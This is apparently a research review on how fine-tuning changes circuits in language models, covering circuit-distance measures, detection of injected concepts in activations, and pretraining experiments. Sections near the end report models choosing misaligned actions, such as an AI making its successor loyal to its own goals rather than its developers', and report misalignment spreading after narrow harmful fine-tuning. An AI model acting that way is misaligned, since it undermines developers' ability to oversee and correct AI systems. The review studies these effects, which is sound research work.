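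Any cutoff can make a strengthened connection look new, as in the toy model, and a relative cutoff can also make an unchanged one disappear. Suppose an edge has a score of 0.12 and the top 5% begins at 0.10. If fine-tuning strengthens other edges until the top 5% begins at 0.20, this edge leaves the circuit although its effect is unchanged. An edge with a score near the cutoff can enter and leave the circuit several times, and each crossing raises the change rate even if the edge ends where it began.

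Choosing tasks that the model does badly avoids one bias but introduces another, because it's unclear what the "before" circuit does. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit agrees with the full model, whether the model is right or wrong. The initial circuit for addition and subtraction up to 100 was 77.5% faithful to a model that got fewer than half of the answers right. Such a circuit may mostly predict that some number comes next.

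Wang and colleagues tried to show that these early circuits are real by altering 10% to 90% of the examples, extracting the circuit again, and dividing the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either. The pretrained model's circuits were much more stable than those of a randomly initialised network. This shows that they aren't just noise, but a model that had learned only to output a number would also have more stable circuits than a random network. If the early circuits do only that, then the circuits before and after fine-tuning perform different computations, and a large change between them is to be expected. The pretrained model might still have a weak addition circuit that falls below the cutoff.

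Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, remove the cutoff. They add up how much every edge's causal effect $I$ changes between the weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

$$CD = \sum_{j} \left| I_j(\theta') - I_j(\theta) \right|$$

Each $j$ is an edge, and the nodes it connects are individual weight matrices. They tracked this distance through supervised fine-tuning of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and choosing the right pronoun. Fine-tuning replaced many of the critical components for the pronoun task, even though accuracy on it was above 85% from the start. Circuits also moved in a test where the starting accuracy was 100%. Wang and colleagues' explanation for the earlier findings is therefore incomplete, because circuits move even on tasks a model has mastered. It is still partly right, since circuits moved further on tasks the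 model had not mastered.

This distance also has a weakness, because it increases even when fine-tuning only amplifies existing effects. If four edges have effects of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, doubling all of them gives a distance of 1.0. Reversing their order, so that the weakest edge becomes the strongest, gives only 0.8. Chen and colleagues divide by the range of effects to make tasks comparable, but this doesn't separate amplification from reordering. A rank correlation between the effects before and after fine-tuning would, because it is 1 for the doubling and −1 for the reversal.

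Chen and colleagues extract the circuit twice from the same model, each time with a random fifth of the data, and call the rank correlation between the two versions circuit stability. This is a useful control, since a difference before and after fine-tuning means little if two samples of the same data produce circuits that differ as much. Attention matrices changed much more than MLP matrices, which they attribute to attention holding skills while MLP blocks hold knowledge. But the attention circuits were also less stable, so some of their apparent change is probably measurement error.

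### Predicting the circuit before fine-tuning

If circuits move this much, a researcher who wants to fine-tune only the important components can't rely on the starting model to identify them. In August 2026 some of the same researchers tried to predict where the circuit would end up. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, begin with the attribution score $E(a)$ of a component $a$, computed as in edge attribution. They fine-tune very briefly, on 1% of the data for one epoch at 1% of the usual learning rate, to find the direction $\Delta\theta$ in which training moves the weights. They then extrapolate $K$ times as far:

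$$E_{\text{after}}(a) \approx E_{\text{before}}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right] \cdot K\Delta\theta$$

$S$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. For a single weight with $E = \theta^2$ that moves from 1 to 2, the formula gives $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 4) \times 1 = 4$, which is exactly right. Real scores are more complicated, and real training doesn't move the weights in a straight line.

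They tested the prediction on Mistral 7B by ranking components and comparing the top 50 with the top 50 of a fully fine-tuned copy. The percentages give the share in common:

| Task | Ranking from the starting model | Ranking after the brief fine-tuning | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Choosing the right pronoun | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| Choosing the right name | 20% | 22% | 32% |
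| Naming the next parameter in code documentation | 24% | 22% | 28% |

The prediction beats the starting model on every task, but it still finds only 14 to 18 of the 50 components. It also relied on the fully fine-tuned model, because Chen, Zhu and Wang chose the range of $K$ for each task by checking which values agreed best with that model. They also trained a small network to predict $K$, using the same agreement as its training target. Tasks on which the model starts near zero work with $K$ anywhere from 10 to 80, while tasks it already does well need 10 or less. Chen and colleagues infer that a model that starts out poor at a task lacks more of the mechanism and has to change more.

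The low agreement in the starting-model column, where at most 12 of the 50 most important components were already in the top 50, is weaker evidence against the entity-tracking result than it seems, because the two studies measure different things. Prakash and colleagues asked whether the old heads could still do the task, and a component can keep doing its job while others overtake it in the ranking. The figures would also be easier to interpret alongside the overlap between two full fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, fine-tuning has no unique end state.

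A ranking's overlap with the final circuit may not determine how useful it is for training, either. When highly ranked components received more LoRA capacity, accuracy on arithmetic was 83.5% with the starting model's ranking, 99.6% with the ranking after the brief fine-tuning, and 100% with the predicted ranking. The ranking after the brief fine-tuning did this well even though, on the four tasks above, it agreed with the final circuit no better than the starting model's did. On harder arithmetic, it lost its advantage over the starting model's ranking, while the predicted ranking held up much better.

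Even a perfect prediction would not show that fine-tuning reuses old mechanisms. The method measures which way the training data push the starting weights, and that push can create a new feature as easily as it can strengthen an old one. In Boursier and Flammarion's two-layer network, for instance, training from the pretrained weights reliably turns the spare neuron towards a feature the network had never represented.

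## A detection circuit that appears after preference training

Most of the circuit comparisons so far start from a model that can already do part of the task. A better candidate for new circuitry would be an ability that the base model seems to lack and whose mechanism researchers have traced in the fine-tuned model. The most fully traced candidate is the ability of some chat models to report that a researcher has tampered with their activations.

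### Injecting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the test, called concept injection, on Anthropic's Claude models. The researcher tells the model that "thoughts" can be injected into its activations, then asks whether it detects one. On some trials the researcher adds a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream, and on control trials adds nothing. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. They reported the injection before writing anything from which they could have inferred the concept.

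Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism, mainly in Google's Gemma3-27B. They computed each concept vector $v_c$ as the activation at the last token of "Tell me about" followed by the concept, minus the average over 100 unrelated words. They then added it at layer 37 of 62, usually multiplied by a strength $\alpha$ of 4. GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies, which gives two rates:

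- **Detection rate:** the share of injected trials on which the model claims to notice something.
- **False positive rate:** the share of control trials on which it makes the same claim.

A model that says yes on 40% of trials both with and without an injected vector has detected nothing, so the difference between the two rates matters more than either rate. Naming the injected concept is a separate, less surprising ability, because adding a vector for bread directly makes the word "bread" more likely but has no such direct link to the claim that someone injected it.

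The instruct version of Gemma3-27B detected 38% of injections across 500 concepts, with no false positives. It reported 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never reported 63 of them.

### The effect of preference training

The base version of Gemma3-27B did not distinguish injected trials from control trials. It answered yes on 42.3% of control trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials at strengths up to 4. The base model received the conversation as plain text labelled "User" and "Assistant", but this can't explain the whole gap between the base and instruct models, because the instruct model still detected some injections without its chat template, and had no false positives.

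The base model could be weakly sensitive to injections even if its detection rate equals its false positive rate. Strong injections make some replies incoherent, and the judge counted those as non-detections. Suppose an injection makes a fifth of the base model's replies incoherent and raises the share of yes answers among the rest from 42% to 50%. The measured detection rate would be $0.8 \times 50\% = 40\%$, slightly below the 42% false positive rate.

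Macar and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released a checkpoint from each stage of post-training, to find out which stage matters. The base and SFT checkpoints often gave false positives on control trials, and neither distinguished control trials from injected ones. The DPO checkpoint was the first to combine a false positive rate near zero with a moderate detection rate.

They then trained the SFT checkpoint themselves under different conditions. Each run used LoRA and one pass through the same 5,000 preference pairs:

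| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None (official SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen reference copy | +12.8 |
| Another loss that contrasts the two responses | +14.3 |
| DPO with the preferred response chosen at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred responses, with a penalty for moving away from the start | −15.6 |
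| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |

Detection seems to depend on the contrast between a better and a worse response. SFT on the same good responses did not help, even with a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, so the frozen copy in DPO is not the cause. The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Removing any one of eight domains, such as code or safety, left a score of +8.3 to +14.2, and multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9. Detection therefore looks like a side effect of general preference training.

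The run with random preferences gained 12 points over its starting checkpoint, almost half of what ordinary DPO gained. But a model that gives the same answers with and without injection scores zero, so the random run didn't need to be able to detect injections to make this gain. The result also depends on DPO's constant $\beta$. The score was +14.4 with $\beta = 0.1$ and −0.3 with $\beta = 0.5$.

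DPO worked much less well on Gemma. The best of three short runs from the base model scored +4.6, against +38.2 for Google's instruct model. Macar and colleagues suggest that Google's full recipe includes stages or data they could not replicate. The evidence that preference training produces detection comes mostly from OLMo, while the evidence for a circuit comes from Gemma, for which Google has released the necessary dictionaries. Together, these findings do not show that DPO built the Gemma circuit.

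### Evidence carriers and gates

Some concept vectors point along a direction that makes the model say yes, which partly explains why it detects some concepts better than others. Macar and colleagues tested whether this was the full explanation by injecting the difference between two concept vectors, first $v_A - v_B$ and then $v_B - v_A$. If a single direction decided the answer, at most one of the two could trigger detection. Both differences triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs when the model readily detected each concept on its own, and in 3.2% of pairs when it detected neither well.

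They next looked for the components responsible for detection. Replacing the output of the MLP block in layer 45 with its average from runs without injection lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. This block was also the only component whose output raised detection significantly when copied from an injected run into a control run. No single attention head had much effect.

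To look inside the MLP blocks, they used transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to predict a block's output from its input. They ranked the latents by how strongly each one pushed the answer towards "No" and away from "Yes", and called the top 200 "gates". A typical gate is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active when they add or subtract a concept vector, so a plot of its activation against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

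Setting the gates in injected runs back to their control levels lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their levels from injected runs into control runs made the model claim a detection on up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 latents that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no measurable effect. The model therefore seems to report an injection mostly because its usual "No" response is suppressed.

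A gate cannot produce the upside-down V alone. It reads the residual stream through one ReLU, so its activation can only rise or only fall as the strength goes from negative to positive. Other latents have to respond to the injection first. A simplified version needs two:

$$c_+ = \text{ReLU}(\alpha), \qquad c_- = \text{ReLU}(-\alpha), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\left(b - w\,(c_+ + c_-)\right)$$

Here $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the earlier latents, $g$ is the gate, $b$ is its activation without injection and $w$ is the strength of the connection. If $b = 10$ and $w = 2$, the gate's activation falls from 10 to 2 at an injection strength of 4 or −4.

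Macar and colleagues call the earlier latents evidence carriers. Gemma has hundreds of thousands of them, concentrated in the layers just after the injection, and each responds to only some injections. Resetting about 441,000 carriers to their control levels lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Copying all of their activations from injected runs into control runs raised detection in the control runs to only about 10.5%. For six example concepts, resetting the carriers increased the activation of the highest-ranked gate from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950, which confirms that they normally suppress it.

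### Which part is new

The parts of this circuit seem to predate post-training. One carrier for the concept "granite" activates on geological terminology, and one for "constellations" activates on astronomy. Other carriers respond to interjections and informal transitions in any text. The highest-ranked gate activates on web text just before an emphatic "no", as in a product page that answers a customer's question. A base model could use all of these to predict ordinary text. If post-training built anything, it was probably the connection between the carriers and the gates, or the gates' tendency to activate when a user asks about injected thoughts.

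Macar and colleagues describe the circuit in their abstract as "absent in base models", but their results are less clear-cut. For the highest-ranked gate, they describe the upside-down V as substantially weaker in the base model. For a second gate, they call the pattern absent in the main text but substantially weaker in the appendix. They call it absent in both places only for a third gate.

A weaker pattern could have several causes, which the simplified gate makes easier to compare. In each row below, post-training ends with $b = 10$ and $w = 2$, and only the base model differs:

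| What post-training did | Base model's values | Base gate without injection | Base gate at strength 4 or −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created the connection | $b = 10$, $w = 0$ | 10 | 10 |
| Strengthened a weak connection | $b = 10$, $w = 0.2$ | 10 | 9.2 |
| Strengthened the habit of answering "No" | $b = 1$, $w = 2$ | 1 | 0 |

If post-training created the connection, it built a new circuit from existing parts. If it strengthened a weak connection, it amplified an existing circuit. If it only made the gate more active on this kind of question, the gate is an existing feature that now responds to a new trigger, and the mechanism that suppresses it dates from pretraining. Injection would have had little effect in the base model because there was hardly any "No" to remove.

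Measuring the gate's activation without injection would help to separate these cases. The base model claimed to detect an injection on 42% of control trials and the instruct model never did, so at least some of the change must be in the default answer. The default answer can't show whether the connection already worked before training, so the connection may have changed too.

Two aspects of the method could also make the circuit look newer than it is. Macar and colleagues applied transcoders from the instruct model to the base model. If fine-tuning had slightly rotated a gate's direction, these transcoders would understate the gate's activation in the base model. The GPT-4o persona study had the opposite bias because its dictionary came from the base model. Macar and colleagues also repeated their layer-by-layer interventions on the base model and found no component that mattered. But these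 interventions can only reduce or restore a difference between injected and control trials, and the base model's answers showed no such difference.

### Raising detection with one trained vector

Detection also improves a lot with very little training. Macar and colleagues trained one bias vector, which they added to the output of an MLP block in Gemma's instruct model on every run. The training examples covered 400 concepts and taught the model to name the injected word on injected trials and deny detecting anything on control trials. At layer 29, the vector raised detection by 74.7 points on 100 concepts not used in training, still with no false positives, and raised the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points. Removing the refusal direction also raises detection, so refusal training seems to suppress some of the ability.

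They interpret this as eliciting a capacity the model already had. Trained vectors are usually poor evidence for that, but the argument is stronger here because the vector is the same on injected and control trials. The information that distinguishes the two must therefore come from the rest of the network, whose weights did not change.

However, the result shows this capacity only in the instruct model, not whether the base model had it too. Training the same kind of vector in the base model would be a more direct test. If that vector produced accurate detection, post-training could not have built the part of the network that registers the injection.

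The trained vector also appears to bypass the gates. With the vector added, the highest-ranked gate was suppressed and the late layers accounted for more of an injection's effect, partly through latents that had played no visible part before. A model can therefore detect injections well without relying much on the gates, so the base model could have the underlying signal even if it lacks the gate pattern.

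The vector also did not improve self-knowledge in general. Macar and colleagues found that it lowered the model's success rate at recognising replies that someone else had written and placed in its turn, from 36.3% to 16.1%. The model's replies also became about half as long, and it was less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer to a multiple-choice question. The vector seems mainly to make the model more assertive when it answers questions about itself.

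Changing the prompt alone can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct without fine-tuning it. According to Macar and colleagues' summary, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works. Intermediate layers showed signs of the injection even when the written answer did not. So a base model's failure to detect an injection on one prompt is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

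### Rival explanations

Other groups dispute what the models are detecting, which matters for whether the mechanism is new. One worry is that injection disturbs any confident "No", whatever the question. Macar and colleagues cite a test on Mistral-22B in which injection shifted the answer to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" towards yes about as much as the answer to the detection question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used the same control on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and concluded that there was no general bias towards yes, because the control signal averaged about zero. But the detection and control signals had a correlation of 0.999 across layers and strengths, which is what a general bias would produce.

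Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a more limited bias in much larger models. Qwen3-235B rarely said yes to plain questions with an obvious negative answer, but it often said yes when they worded other questions in the same way as the injection question. At many layers, it claimed that a different model had received an injection as often as it said this about itself. At one of the better settings, it said on 29% of trials that it felt like it had hands, and on 16% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported its own injections more often than it made these claims at that setting, so the bias explains only part of the effect.

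They also found that detection carries little information about the concept. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Stopping the injection before the model began to answer barely changed detection at most layers, but at the middle and later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. This agrees with Macar and colleagues' finding that detection and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms. It also fits the idea that the model answers "No" by default and that many different disturbances can switch off that default.

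Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may be responding to anything unusual, including unusual text. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these trials as injections. When offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish injections from manipulated text. Gemma-3-27B, the model whose circuit Macar and colleagues traced, also failed this version of the test.

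If this account is right, more of the mechanism probably dates from pretraining. Noticing that something doesn't fit its context would help a model predict text, and the carriers that respond to interjections and abrupt transitions would naturally be part of that ability. Post-training would then have linked this existing sensitivity to a new kind of answer. *Steering Awareness* reached a similar conclusion about a model fine-tuned to detect steering. Singh and colleagues did not compare base models with their chat versions, so their results make this account plausible but don't test it.

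Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, question the traced circuit. They point out that a transcoder only approximates the model's computation and that a language-model judge may be unreliable. Their task avoids both problems by giving the model a prompt with ten labelled tokens and asking it to name the one that received an injection or answer "none". They score the answer from the probabilities at the first output token.

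Three instruct models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right token on 44% to 66% of injected trials, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. These rates overstate general performance because the researchers selected the concepts on which the models did best. Injecting random vectors of the same size left accuracy below 10%. The size of a disturbance therefore can't explain the reports by itself, which counts against the simplest version of the anomaly account.

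Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads. In each model, sets of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer mostly determined which token it named. They then copied the middle-layer heads' outputs from an injection at one token and the later heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the later heads' token 38% to 40% of the time and the other token at most 5% of the time.

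Macar and colleagues had found that disabling whole attention layers barely changed detection in Gemma3-27B. This need not conflict with the findings of Zou and colleagues. Naming a position requires the model to carry information between tokens, which attention does, and they did not examine the MLP blocks. They also searched for heads that work together, which a test of one head or layer at a time can miss.

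All three models had already gone through post-training, so the study can't show when the heads acquired these roles. Its task would work well on OLMo's public checkpoints, because it needs neither a judge nor a dictionary fitted to one version of the model. If the same heads already influenced the SFT checkpoint's answers, even weakly, preference training would have strengthened an existing circuit.

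## Experiments that change what the starting model has learned

Most of the studies so far compare a starting model with its fine-tuned version to find what they share. Researchers can also change the starting model. If fine-tuning works through inherited features, models that learned different things in pretraining should respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Testing this gives stronger evidence than comparing two finished models, because the researchers control the supposed cause.

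Even if a result changes with pretraining, it may come from a new feature. In Boursier and Flammarion's two-layer network, a new feature still depended on pretraining.

### Pretraining runs that differ only by chance

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, built an artificial world of 5,175 cities with known map coordinates. The pretraining text contains statements from seven geometric tasks, such as the distance between two cities, but never gives the coordinates, so a model has to infer where the cities are.

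Researchers pretrained 278 copies of a transformer with six layers and 128 dimensions. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. The researchers then fine-tuned every copy on a new task, finding the angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples mixed cities from both regions, so a model needed a single map covering both to do well.

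Yang and Park count a model as generalising if it scores above 20.5%, where always giving the most common angle would score 10%. By that standard, 216 of the 278 models failed. Scores ranged from 7% to 50%, though the final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 that generalised best, and one or two would be expected by chance. Fine-tuning seeds mattered less than pretraining runs, which accounted for 74% of the variance in scores when the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models with ten seeds each.

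Almost every model learned the fine-tuning task itself, with a median accuracy of 89% on new single-region examples. Many models that failed the mixed test did as well on these as models that passed. But the models that generalised tended to have changed their weights less (a correlation of −0.40). Yang and Park then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the activations at layer 5, where they read out each model's map. Accuracy on single-region examples ranged from 10% to 86%, and the models that still learned the task tended to be the ones that generalised. Models with an unsuitable map had apparently learned the task by reshaping the map, and what they learned did not extend to mixed examples. The same fine-tuning data therefore led some models to reuse the map they had inherited and others to alter it, and accuracy on single-region examples was a poor guide to which had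 happened.

### Moving a representation into another model

The differences between seeds don't prove that the map is the cause. Yang and Park first tested this by adding each city's true coordinates to the residual stream, through a learned linear transformation, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. The mixed-region score rose from 17% to 90%, but it stayed at 17% with shuffled coordinates, which gave each city a consistent but wrong position. A correct map is therefore enough to raise the score, at least when the model receives it from outside.

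The second test moved a map from one model to another. They chose one of the best models as a teacher and a model that had failed as the recipient. They continued the recipient's pretraining on ordinary text with an extra loss that pulls its layer-5 activations towards the teacher's:

$$L = \|h_5(x; \theta) - h_5(x; \theta_{\text{teacher}})\|^2$$

They then fine-tuned the recipient with this loss still switched on. For comparison, they trained the recipient to copy the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its activations. The table gives the scores on the mixed-region test, where the third recipient comes from a separate experiment on pretraining data:

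| Recipient | Ordinary fine-tuning | After copying the teacher's outputs | After copying the teacher's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failed model | 10% | 7% | 28% |
| Second failed model | 8% | 7% | 27% |
| Model pretrained with the regions kept apart | 8% | 8% | 32% |

Two models can agree on the most likely next token for most of their pretraining text and still differ in what fine-tuning can achieve with them. Before any copying, the first failed model already agreed with its teacher 81% of the time.

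However, the transplanted map did not last when Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way. One recipient reached 20% before falling back to 13%, and the other reached only 10%. To keep the map, they had to use the teacher's activations to guide the model throughout fine-tuning, so the experiment changed the fine-tuning signal as well as the starting point.

In a larger test with 274 teachers and one recipient, the recipient's score correlated with each teacher's own score when fine-tuned under the penalty on changing its map (0.70). In a smaller test with 29 teachers and three recipients, the gains did not rise with the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.21). Yang and Park explain that the ordinary score also reflects how much fine-tuning reshapes the map. These results suggest that the pretrained representation is one of two large influences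 on generalisation, although the paper's title says that it "determines" generalisation.

### Leaving something out of pretraining

The third recipient in the table came from a group of models that Yang and Park pretrained on text in which no statement related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. These models learned a separate map of each region, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs that started from them passed the mixed-region test. The researchers then supplied the missing statements after pretraining, using all seven original tasks. Again, none of 25 runs passed, and the two maps blurred into each other without forming a single map.

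The counts are limited evidence because the 25 runs came from only five pretrained models, with five fine-tuning seeds each, and 78% of ordinary models also failed the test. If these five models were no different from ordinary ones, all five could fail by chance up to about 28% of the time. The separate maps that the researchers saw in the activations are better evidence that the late statements came too late.

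Training the model to copy activations from a teacher that had seen mixed statements raised the score to 32%, although the fine-tuning examples still never mixed the regions. The starting model lacked the relation between the regions. Ordinary fine-tuning did not build it, but training on the teacher's activations did, so the network was able to represent it.

### Varying the share of misaligned examples

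Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, changed the pretraining data to study emergent misalignment. Their synthetic prompts are sequences of three to six hidden "steps", each written as a short string of tokens that varies between occurrences. A domain determines which steps can follow one another, and a task determines which steps belong in the answer.

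Each task has two valid answers. In the easiest task, the answer is either the last step or the first. In the hardest, the possible steps are split into two fixed halves, and the answer is either all the steps in the prompt that belong to one half or all those that belong to the other. The researchers label one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is harmful in itself.

They pretrained four copies of GPT-2 small from scratch, with misaligned answers making up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples. Each copy then went through 3,000 steps of SFT on aligned answers for every combination of domain and task, followed by eight steps on misaligned answers for just one combination. They then measured how often each copy gave misaligned answers in the other 95 combinations.

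When the eight steps used the easiest task, 15–18% of the other answers were misaligned, whatever the share in pretraining. When they used the hardest task, the figure rose from about 7% at the lowest share to about 15% at the highest. The increase could simply mean that the trained combination became more misaligned, so Askin and colleagues also divided the misalignment rate in the other answers by the rate in that combination. This ratio rose from 20% to 37% for the hardest task and stayed between 27% and 31% for the easiest.

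Their explanation is that a model must see the misaligned answers in pretraining to build the representations that let misalignment on a hard task spread. A related result supports this, since across six tasks in a smaller version of the testbed, misalignment spread further between domains when the aligned model had learned the task well. A model that has learned a task well may use one computation for it in every domain, so that a change made in one domain affects them all. For an easy task, the model would learn such a computation at any of the four shares.

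These results call for caution because the study pretrained only one model per share, and Yang and Park's 278 runs show how much a seed alone can change in a small model. The study also didn't subtract the rate of misaligned answers before the eight harmful steps from the rate after them. If the models that had seen more misaligned answers still gave more of them after SFT, part of the rise would predate the harmful training. Most importantly, every model had seen plenty of misaligned answers. A model pretrained without any would be the best test of whether fine-tuning can spread a behaviour that the model did not learn in pretraining.

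### From synthetic worlds to language models

Researchers can pretrain 278 copies of a small synthetic model, which would be impractical with a large one. They can also tell what a good representation looks like, because the cities have a true map, while language has no agreed equivalent. But both testbeds are simpler than real training in ways that could exaggerate the role of pretraining. In Yang and Park's test, the fine-tuning examples never show the relation being tested, so a model can succeed only by drawing on something outside those examples. Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely omit a relation so completely.

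Yang and Park checked part of their result in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small models each available in ten versions with different pretraining seeds. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on sentences stating which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. The training text also included questions about which country 240 of the people lived in. Yang and Park then tested the models on the same question for the other 160 people, so the models had to combine two facts.

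In Pythia-160M, copying activations from a strong seed at layer 10 of 12 raised the weakest seed's score from 22% to 40%. A control that kept the weak model close to its own original activations at the same layer reached only 26%. Copying at layer 2 did no better than that control. In Pythia-410M, copying at layers 20 and 22 of 24 outperformed the control in 22 of 24 settings and raised the weaker recipient's score from 28% to between 47% and 56%.

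This shows that copying another seed's deeper activations can help a language model generalise, but it is weaker evidence about why seeds differ under ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park chose the two teachers for Pythia-410M by their scores under a penalty on changing their activations. One of them scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, the same as the weaker recipient had scored in that comparison. The comparison across the ten versions also used a single fine-tuning seed, so it can't separate luck in pretraining from luck in fine-tuning.

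Both groups say they don't know whether their findings hold at larger scale. The synthetic results show that fine-tuning can have different effects on models with nearly equal loss, and that pretraining data can affect how far a later change spreads. They don't show how large either effect is in a commercial model.

### Pretraining on different stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four much larger models that differed only in what their training text said about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on 550 billion tokens. The first received ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI, using a list of keywords that flagged about 9% of the data. The third and fourth received ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly or well, respectively,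 in high-stakes situations. The researchers trained only one model per condition because each took about 20,000 GPU hours, at an estimated cost of $35,000.

They tested the models with 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered two actions. In one, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the "article" questions but not those in the "textbook" questions. The percentages show how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

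| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that picks at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% may reflect more guessing as easily as more misalignment. The rise also did not carry over to the textbook questions. The fall to 9% and 6% is much clearer. The base model learned an expectation about how an AI assistant behaves, and this affected its answers even on questions about situations the documents never described.

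The differences partly survived post-training. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. But the model pretrained on documents about misaligned AIs also ended up less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may target an undesirable behaviour more easily if the model has seen more of it early on. In terms of features, it might be easier to weaken a trait that the base model represents clearly. They did not examine the models' internals, so this is only a possibility.

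### What the emergent misalignment result means

Tice and colleagues also tested whether alignment pretraining protects a model against emergent misalignment, and they report finding no protective effect. This might count against the idea that harmful fine-tuning activates a character inherited from pretraining. If pretraining had made the assistant's character more benign, the malicious one should have been harder to bring out.

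One reply is that the relevant characters were still in the data. The keyword list targeted AI companies, technical terms, science-fiction machines such as HAL 9000, and robots and other non-human minds described in negative terms. It did not target human villains, whose words can strongly activate the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. A novel about a human poisoner would pass the filter, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs leaves such villains in the data.

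The persona selection model also predicts that a modest change in the starting weights would matter little. Suppose, for illustration, that a malicious assistant has a weight of 45% after ordinary pretraining and 9% after alignment pretraining. Its odds are then 0.82 and 0.10, which differ by a factor of about eight. If each harmful training example is twice as likely to come from the malicious character as from the benign one, each example doubles the odds, so three more examples would offset the lower starting weight. Fine-tuning sets for emergent misalignment usually contain thousands of examples. By this reasoning, only a starting weight very close to zero would protect the model.

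The negative result doesn't refute the inherited-persona account, partly because the account predicted little about this experiment. The result is harder to reconcile with the narrower idea that fine-tuning activates the web's picture of a hostile AI, since the synthetic documents changed that picture without preventing the effect. It is also compatible with harmful fine-tuning building the behaviour itself. Researchers could learn more by counting how many harmful examples each model needs before it becomes misaligned, because the persona account predicts a delay. They could also learn more by removing malicious characters of every kind from pretraining, although finding them all would be difficult, and a model that has never read about malice might differ from an ordinary one in many other ways.

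### Predicting the outcome from the starting model

If inherited features decide what fine-tuning produces, researchers should be able to predict some of the outcome beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried this with two instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They used LoRA to fine-tune the models on narrow datasets such as insecure code and risky financial advice, and a language-model judge scored how harmless the answers to each evaluation question were. The main evaluation sets had 320 questions about harmful subjects and 1,414 ordinary user questions, and the researchers sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question.

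For the prediction, they ran only the question through the model as it was before the narrow fine-tuning. They projected the question's activation $a_i$ onto 150 random directions $d_j$ and squared the results:

$$z_{ij} = (a_i^\top d_j)^2$$

A Lasso regression, which sets the coefficients of unhelpful inputs to zero, then used these 150 numbers to predict each question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning. On held-out questions, it explained 20–50% of the variance, whether the activations came from the pretrained base model or the instruction-tuned model. The base model's own harmlessness scores were weaker predictors, with an average correlation of about 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variance.

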